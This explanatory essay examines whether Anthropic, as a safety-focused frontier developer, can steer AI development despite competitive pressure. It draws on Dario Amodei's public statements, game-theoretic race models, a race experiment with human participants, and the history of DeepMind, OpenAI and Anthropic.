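# Whether one safety-minded AI developer can steer the technology against competitive pressure

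## The claim that AI can be steered but not stopped

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, compete for customers, investors, computing power and staff. The first to reach a new capability tends to benefit. One frontier developer, Anthropic, has presented itself since its founding in 2021 as the one that puts safety first. Can such a company change how the whole industry develops AI while competition still rewards speed?

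In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay about understanding what happens inside AI models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He said a decade in the field had taught him that progress in the underlying technology is "inexorable" because the forces behind it are too strong for anyone to halt. But he thought people could change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose, and the details of how they release the technology to society.

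Most of the essay is about whether researchers will be able to diagnose faults in AI models before the models become very powerful. Developers train models rather than program them, so even they cannot say precisely why a model produces one word and not another. Interpretability research tries to find out. Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years it would provide a reliable way to diagnose faults in very advanced models, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Steering, in this case, means having the diagnostic method ready before those systems exist, either by speeding up interpretability research or by slowing AI development.

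He has since returned to the image with varying confidence. In the essay he thought "great positive impact" was possible. A month later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he compared AI to a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it, but that people can turn "10 degrees" from its course. The next day he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he could "maybe hope to do a little to steer the technology" (Duffy, *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*). In January 2026 he still called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. These claims differ in size, and evidence that AI can be steered a little may fall well short of showing that steering can have a great positive impact.

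### The developers, and the split from OpenAI

In late 2026, the American frontier developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), run by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind (Gemini), run by Demis Hassabis; Anthropic (Claude); Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg; and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are behind them, but publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run those models. Some competitors also do business with each other. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

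Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build a model people could trust more. His own accounts of the departure differ in emphasis. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, quotes his 2023 account. In it, he said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that more computing power would keep improving models almost without limit. The group also believed that models would need alignment, meaning work to make them act as people intend.

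In June 2026 he gave a harsher version in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a Bloomberg interview (Chang, 2026). He said there had been disagreements over safety, but that people at Anthropic disagree with him too, and disagreement alone is not enough reason to leave. He said distrust made it hard to stay, along with what he called disturbing patterns of behaviour and dishonesty. He gave no specific example in that answer, and he was talking about his largest competitor, so this is best read as one side's account.

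Anthropic's founders chose to compete with OpenAI rather than argue inside it. "You go off and do your thing," Amodei told Chang, and the market and public opinion will judge. This choice assumed that a company can change an industry by doing well in it. For some years Anthropic was too small to test that assumption properly. By February 2026, Rogelberg reported, it was valued at $380 billion, compared with an estimated $500 billion for OpenAI. In June, Chang said to Amodei that Anthropic was now worth nearly a trillion dollars, more than OpenAI.

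### The argument against stopping

Amodei argues that it would be futile for Anthropic to stop building AI, even if its leaders think the technology is dangerous. He expects that if Anthropic stopped training new models, several American competitors would carry on and the field would advance without it. If all the American companies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, he expects that Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead.

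Amodei made the argument about China most bluntly in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Opponents of American AI legislation often say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He gave two reasons for concern. He does not think authoritarian governments would use powerful AI well, and without a lead over them, democracies would be in a race that leaves no time for safety. His conditions for a pause follow from the same reasoning. He described them in June 2026, just after Anthropic published a statement about a possible pause, prompted by the prospect of AI that could develop itself. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026), an ABC News report, recounts his explanation that every relevant player, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to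 agree to a pause that others could verify. He added that he does not trust China at all, but also that "we should be willing to at least try".

The claim that nobody can stop AI is a forecast about what other people would do, and it has weaknesses. The first step establishes that progress would continue without Anthropic, but not that it would be as fast, since the remaining companies would have one fewer strong competitor to keep up with. Every other developer can also make the same argument. OpenAI can point to Anthropic and Google, and Google can point to OpenAI. If each finds the argument persuasive, they all continue, and each one's prediction about the others comes true. The reasoning can be sound for each company and still produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

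Amodei's own position on chip exports makes the Chinese step of the argument weaker than "absolutely correct" suggests. He wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. In the essay he estimated that well-enforced controls could give the democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to make their systems safer. He told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, perhaps six months could go to safety, though he allowed that the whole plan might prove futile. If American and Chinese developers reach powerful AI together, he expects the pressure to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". On this view, a permanent halt remains out of reach, but the Americans could slow down by some months, depending on chip policy, which governments can change.

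This matters because people can easily hear "we can't stop" as "we can't slow down", and Amodei's position on slowing has changed, at least in tone. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), whose title refers to the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported that Amodei reacted angrily in mid-2025 to being called a doomer who wants to slow things down. By September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow its pace. He still does not want the technology shut down, as he told Chang in June.

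"Inexorable" also needs a technical qualification. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the following two years at perhaps 20 or 25 percent. This is compatible with the image of a bus that nobody can stop, since progress could still stall on its own. But it does mean he is less certain that progress will continue than that trying to halt it is futile.

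Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion that it would be pointless to stop making them. Tracey Follows, a futurist whom Duffy quoted, called Amodei's warnings of mass unemployment "part truth-telling, part reputation management", and added that if nobody impeded the technology, Anthropic could later say that it had warned people. The same suspicion applies to the bus analogy. Anthropic's interest does not show that the argument is false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

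### What would count as steering

From here on, "steering" means changing the order, uses, safeguards or pace of the industry's AI development from what they would have been without the developer. The definition includes pace, which Amodei left out of his list, because his own plan to use part of a lead for safety is about pace.

The definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without Anthropic. Even if the industry became more careful after Anthropic arrived, it might have done so anyway, because the models grew more dangerous, legislators were watching, or large customers began asking difficult questions. It is also unclear what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there, or they might have scattered into universities. The investors' money would have gone somewhere else, quite possibly to a developer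 that cared less about safety. Someone who thinks the founders would have argued for caution at OpenAI will credit Anthropic with a smaller effect than someone who thinks the money would have gone to a less careful developer, even if they agree on every fact about what the company did.

Nor does the definition require the change to be an improvement. A developer that makes everyone else go faster has steered the industry too.

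### Its own conduct, its rivals' conduct, and the rules

In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into the subject, and tried to appeal to their self-interest by saying that Anthropic meant to use interpretability commercially, so competitors who disliked that prospect should invest too. He also asked governments for the export controls and for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. A developer can try to change its own conduct, its rivals' conduct, or the rules that bind them all, and each attempt needs a different kind of proof.

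A developer's own conduct is the easiest thing to document. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and sometimes what it refuses to sell. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei described constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and said a company using it can tell Congress what those principles are. The practice exists whether or not other companies adopt it, but to count as restraint it should also require the company to give something up. Amodei told Chang that cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China cost the company several hundred million dollars, when that was a significant fraction of its revenue. Even if his figure is exactly right, it measures what Anthropic gave up, while the effect on the industry depends on what the lost customers did next. If they got much the same service from another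 supplier, the decision reduced Anthropic's revenue but had little effect on the industry.

Anthropic's influence on its rivals is harder to establish. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic has pulled other companies along, and that some of them copy it while attacking it, or do the right thing grudgingly while pretending to do something different. He calls this the race to the top. This claim is hard to test by asking the rivals, because a denial would fit it as well as an admission. Better evidence would be a practice that a rival adopted after Anthropic did, in recognisably the same form, at some expense, and before any law or big customer demanded it. Testimony or internal documents from the rival would be better still.

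His own example shows how hard it can be to tell which company influenced which. "We do interpretability research, they start interpretability research," he said of Hassabis's company, describing how the two firms inspire each other. But according to his essay, Chris Olah, now a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the first to attempt a systematic programme of this kind, and he worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Google DeepMind may still have followed Anthropic in its later work. However, the idea was already present at two of the companies that Anthropic is supposed to have inspired, so going first in a given year is weak evidence of influence.

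It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's attempts to shape common rules for AI developers have had any effect. In April 2025 Amodei thought it too early to require interpretability tests by law and asked only for disclosure. By June 2026, as Leath reported, he wanted the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessment had shown to be unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation. None of this counts as steering until a rule binds the other developers. Even then, there would need to be evidence that Anthropic's intervention changed the law's wording or legislators' votes, and that the law led companies to do something they were not already doing. A successful rule would reach further than any single company's good behaviour, since it would also bind developers who would not behave well voluntarily.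 It would also be the hardest kind of success to credit to one company, because many people shape any law.

### Who is entitled to steer

Amodei has said that he should not be the one deciding. In November 2025 he told Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," in the exchange that Rogelberg discussed. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost by accident". In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, though he did not think this meant that only one or a few companies would exist.

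This sits uneasily with the theory of influence on which he founded the company. He told Chang that being the preeminent AI company is valuable because it lets you pull the rest of the industry along. The better that works, the more the direction of the technology depends on people nobody elected. He proposes regulation as the remedy, and says his discomfort is one reason he has always supported it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not believe him. When Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that relied on AI in November 2025, LeCun said the company was frightening legislators to achieve regulatory capture, in which a firm bends the rules to its own advantage. He said this would harm the open models that compete with Anthropic's. To answer that objection, a law that Anthropic helped to write would have to restrain Anthropic at least as much as it restrained everyone else.

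## Why competition penalises a cautious developer

Amodei's argument against stopping depends on what Anthropic's competitors would do next. Several researchers have studied this kind of problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Their models leave out almost everything about real companies, but they show exactly how cautious a developer can be and still compete, and what determines that limit.

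### How much safety a leader can afford

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's level of safety. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

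If the winner's AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by an amount Δ. The report gives the result in a few lines, but the steps are easy to fill in. If the runner-up accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and could expect a payoff of just under s − Δ. So overtaking pays whenever

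s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a lead of 0.2 offsets a fifth of complete safety. With that lead and enmity of 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, because second place is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and winning with its safety cut to 0.2 is worth the same. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and nearly 0.4 by overtaking. It would overtake, the leader would cut its safety to just below 0.6 to regain the lead, and the two would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues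 call this a ratchet effect.

The leader in this example would like to be safer, because it too would lose everything in a disaster, but it can't be safer and still win. The limit depends on the runner-up's attitude, since the runner-up decides whether to overtake. If the runner-up thought defeat was as bad as disaster, it would have nothing to lose by taking risks, and the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2, which is its actual lead. The leader can exceed that level only because the runner-up is reluctant to cause a disaster. A leader can therefore be more careful if its rivals do not dread its victory.

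The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the report's formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% when enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the risk falls to 50%. When enmity is 0.5, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and zero if they are unknown. Public information raises the risk because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers sell access to their models, so each has a fair idea of how its rivals' released models compare with its own. Their situation is probably closer to the public case than to complete ignorance.

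The model has one finishing line, and even the smallest advantage decides the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models a race between two countries with technological uncertainty, so greater capability raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. This makes both cutting corners and relying on a lead less certain to succeed.

### Why a developer undercounts the danger it creates

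In *Racing to the Precipice*, going faster is dangerous only because a hurried team skips precautions, but speed can be dangerous even if nobody does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that safety researchers can make progress by using the models available at the time. If new models replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long with each, and the industry reaches every level of capability knowing less about safety.

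Gan (2026) models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how fast to go by deciding what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. If it spends less, safety knowledge has longer to build up before the most dangerous AI models arrive, but there are also more months in which something could go wrong at each stage.

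Gan calls the net benefit of delay "the value of a month". A value of 1% means that one more month of delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff period, by 0.01. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month reaches a certain threshold, or hurdle. For a developer in a race of equals, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. The developers compete for a commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything they stand to gain. The rest is value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. The higher κ is, the more a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

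The formula comes from comparing what a developer loses and gains by arriving one month sooner:

1. **The loss.** Its speed adds to a hazard that threatens all N developers, because a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what every one of them has at stake. But it counts only the threat to its own stake, which is one Nth of the total. If the value of a month is V, the developer counts V/N.
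2. **The gain.** It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r, and it has a better chance of the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. It keeps all of this gain for itself. The factor (N − 1)/N is there because that is the chance that somebody else would otherwise have won.
3. **The hurdle.** The developer stops speeding up when V/N equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

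A common rule would set the same research share for every developer. If everyone slows down together, nobody's odds of winning change, so the prize drops out of the calculation. The calculation also includes the danger to all the developers rather than to one, which leaves the hurdle at r.

Gan works this out for three developers, with r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075 per month. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. A racing developer would therefore accept a month's delay only if it did 33 times as much good as the developers would require if they acted together. Of the 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (the part of the risk that falls on the other developers),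 and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

The table gives the results when Gan removes the contest, the hazard externality or both.

| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only (each developer counts all the hazard it adds) | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only (speed does not affect who wins) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
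| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The two forces reinforce each other. Because a racing developer counts only a third of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much as it otherwise would. This makes it hard to say how much of the problem is due to the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other force closes only 39%.

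In the model, safety research makes speed less dangerous, so racing developers use up part of its benefit by going faster. If every developer raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing developers would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same amount of safety research under a common rule, it would be about 4%.

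These percentages are calculated from illustrative judgments, not measurements, in a working paper by a single author. The 18-month length of a full-speed takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of developers all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed values for r and π, assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the κ that would make them do so. The 8.3% is therefore mostly a consequence of the assumed speed. It shows that impatience and the hazard externality could not produce such a fast race without the contest, but it doesn't show that real developers are racing that fast.

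The results also depend heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest then explains 44% of the gap in risk, so the hazard externality matters more. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed at all. The model also holds each developer's research share constant throughout the takeoff, and ignores income from customers along the way. It leaves out harm to everyone except the developers, so the true hazard externality is presumably larger than the one in the table. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra, and reports checking all of its output.)

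Regardless of the calibration, if there are at least two developers and arriving early improves the odds of winning a prize, a racing developer will require a greater benefit from a month's delay than a common rule would. It is less certain that developers must race, since Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that both racing and pacing can be stable when the hazard is neither very low nor very high.

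### How people behave in a small race

These models assume that developers work out their own interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people make a simple version of this choice. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

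The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

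In two of the three groups, players could expect far fewer points if both raced than if both played safe. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Participants in both of the riskier groups still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

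The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. People facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices in the race. The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest finding is that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

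The effect that gives the paper its title is weaker. Each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the analysis did not control for participants' first-round choices. A simpler analysis, which did not let the effect of position vary with the players' last moves, estimated that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could also be chance.

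No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how careful the same people would have been on their own. It provides stronger evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. Participants were also more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. Anthropic's race to the top would need competitors to respond in the same way, but companies with investors may behave very differently from online participants playing for a few pounds.

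### When competition leaves safety intact

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. They describe pressure on companies from buyers, liability law and regulation.

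Buyers can push companies to make safer products if they know how safe each product is and are willing to pay more for a safer one. Liability law adds pressure by making companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulation does so by penalising companies for carelessly made products or keeping those products off the market. With enough of this pressure, companies can still compete hard on price and quality, but they lose more than they gain by neglecting safety.

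Askell and colleagues expected customers, liability and regulation to restrain AI developers less well than they restrain other companies. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not be able to measure how dangerous it is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product and so cannot respond by switching to a competitor. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company is able to pay. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. If AI progresses in sudden jumps, a company might gain a decisive advantage before customers or courts have time to react.

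The race may be less intense than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. The race may also have no definite end, in which case developers will go on dealing with one another for years. That makes cooperation easier, because each can reward careful behaviour and retaliate against carelessness.

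Cooperation also depends on trust, and they give a simple rule for how much. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful pays if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is its payoff if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. To take some invented numbers, let a be 4, b be 0, c be 3 and d be 2. Caution then pays if the developer is more than two-thirds sure of its rival. A fine of 1 for carelessness would reduce both c and d by 1, and the developer would need to be only one-third sure. But if the reward for exploiting a careful rival rose from 3 to 5, and there were no fine, no amount of trust would be enough. The same developer, with the same opinion of its rival, could be careful in one market and careless in another.

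Competition can also be harmless, at least to the competitors, if the danger is high enough or low enough. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race for a large, close prize in which developers copy whichever strategy is most successful. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development wins out against the developers' collective interest when its risk of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without being forced to. Below it, they are better off as a group taking risks, and safety rules would leave them worse off. The model includes only the benefits to developers, so a lower risk could still be unacceptable to everyone else. If the prize is far away, steady income along the way matters more than winning, and safe developers tend to do better.

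### What would make caution cheaper

A longer lead lets a developer be more careful. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.5 could take every safety precaution. But only the lead over the nearest rival matters. The lead over China that Amodei hopes to gain from chip export controls would not let Anthropic be more careful while competing with OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips.

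Less enmity has the same effect. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader can again choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A developer could also promise to help a rival that gets ahead. Askell and colleagues note that OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Amodei's account of why he left OpenAI, and his view of what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI, suggest that enmity among today's competitors is high. Because the runner-up's enmity limits the leader's safety, a safety-minded leader has a practical reason to convince its rivals that they would be all right if it won.

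Reducing the prize for arriving first would also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Each developer promises to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which makes losing the race less bad. If developers pledge half and value donated money half as much as money they keep, an enmity of 0.5 effectively falls to a third, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain safety of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

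In Gan's model, making the contest half as sensitive to early arrival reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A more drastic option is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would move everyone, itself included, closer to the danger, so all of them would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some findings private. What they did publish would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

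The remaining option is to make developers pay for more of the hazard they create, for example through liability, fines or compulsory insurance. If each developer in Gan's model took into account all the hazard its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%, even if they kept competing. But a court can collect damages only after the harm has happened, and only up to what the company is worth. For the worst risks, developers would have to face the cost before they release or even train a model. One developer can accept that cost voluntarily, but its rivals will bear it only if they agree to or governments require it.

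## Whether a careful developer speeds up the race by joining it

Anthropic had to become a frontier developer to influence the others in the way its founders intended. That also made it a competitor, and any model good enough for Anthropic to be taken seriously gives its rivals a reason to hurry. People who share its fears about AI disagree about whether its existence makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

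### The case for joining

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of the case, gave four reasons why safety research needs frontier models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, including constitutional AI and debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a person to judge), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on them.

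These are reasons to have access to strong models. They don't show that a safety researcher has to found a company that builds and sells them, since an employee of an existing developer could do the same experiments. Anthropic's founders had tried that at OpenAI. Co-founder Jack Clark told the newsletter Big Technology, which profiled Amodei in mid-2025, that the group had spent half its time there trying to convince other people of its views. Amodei ran the training of OpenAI's models, but he did not control when the company released them or how it deployed them.

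Joining the race also gives a careful developer influence over the rest of the industry. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that if most of the industry does the right thing, the rest has little choice but to follow. A careful developer adds to that majority only if it joins.

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would eagerly fill the gap. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other even though both would do better by cooperating. If tigers surround you in the wilderness and you try to kill them, he says, you have not betrayed them. Some developers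 do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so they were never going to slow down in return.

If he is right about those developers, they do not fit the models in the previous section, where everyone knows they would lose everything in a disaster. But Anthropic's main competitors do not quite match the tigers, because several of their founders also began by saying that AI could be dangerous and that somebody responsible should build it.

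### The same wager, three times

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of these companies, in London in 2010 to build general intelligence and use it to solve other problems. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the leading risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind is the weakest example of the wager, since scientific ambition probably motivated its founding more than fear did, but at least one founder thought the technology very dangerous and helped to build it anyway.

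OpenAI's founders were more explicit. In a May 2015 email that later came out in their lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Big Technology reports that Musk funded OpenAI because he worried that Google could gain control of AI. When they announced OpenAI that December, its founders wrote that it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 charter, which also contains the promise to assist a rival that got close first, OpenAI added that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

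When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, their argument was very close to the one behind OpenAI's founding. Both groups assumed that the technology was coming regardless, and that the people already building it could not be trusted to do it well. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. A careful new developer can therefore lead to another one, if its conduct persuades some other group that they would do better.

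OpenAI also seems to have made AI progress faster. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but according to Big Technology, Google did little with it. OpenAI used the transformer to build GPT, GPT-2 and then GPT-3, a project a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Amodei led that work with 50 to 60% of the company's computing power. Google might have built something similar a little later. But OpenAI, which was supposed to be a counterweight to Google, developed language models further than Google had, partly through the work of people who then left because they were worried about safety.

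### From near the frontier to the front

Anthropic acknowledged that it risked doing the same. It wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid letting safety research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish its work on capabilities, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

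In the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter said an Anthropic employee had recently told them that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, to keep its research relevant, but not at the front, where it would accelerate the race. The commenter thought this might be a reasonable strategy but wondered whether Anthropic was following it, since even a smaller gap suggested that Claude had been ahead of anything the public could use. The commenter also feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

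Some people thought Anthropic had promised more than this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports this but says it was never a hard public commitment. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has said that he never got that impression before he joined. The post criticized Anthropic for not clearing up the confusion.

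The confusion peaked in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. It announced that the new models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under a post called *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a critic compared the announcement with Moskovitz's account and accused Amodei of misleading an investor. Another participant thought the release unreasonable given what Anthropic had said earlier, but thought it unclear whether it had directly increased the risk. Whether a company broke its word and whether it did harm are separate questions.

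Anthropic's public statements since then no longer suggest that it wants to be second. When it launched Claude 4 in May 2025, Amodei said its next models would come faster. He told Big Technology that he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". In June 2026 he told Bloomberg's Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had already said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reported.

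Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier also changed. In 2023 it was mainly research, which needs a model reasonably close to the best. By 2026, Amodei was saying that being the preeminent company let Anthropic get the others to follow, and the best position for doing that is first place.

Anthropic's business gave it another reason to keep up with its competitors. In mid-2025 it earned most of its revenue by selling access to its models to other companies, which build them into their own products. Those companies can replace one model with another, whereas people return to ChatGPT partly out of habit. Aaron Levie, whose company Box is an Anthropic customer, told Big Technology that being six months or a year ahead was clearly an advantage, especially in coding. Amodei told Chang that he chose business customers because consumer products reward engagement and even addiction, so selling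 to businesses conflicted less with the company's values. That may be true, but the choice also made it hard for Anthropic to stay even slightly behind other developers.

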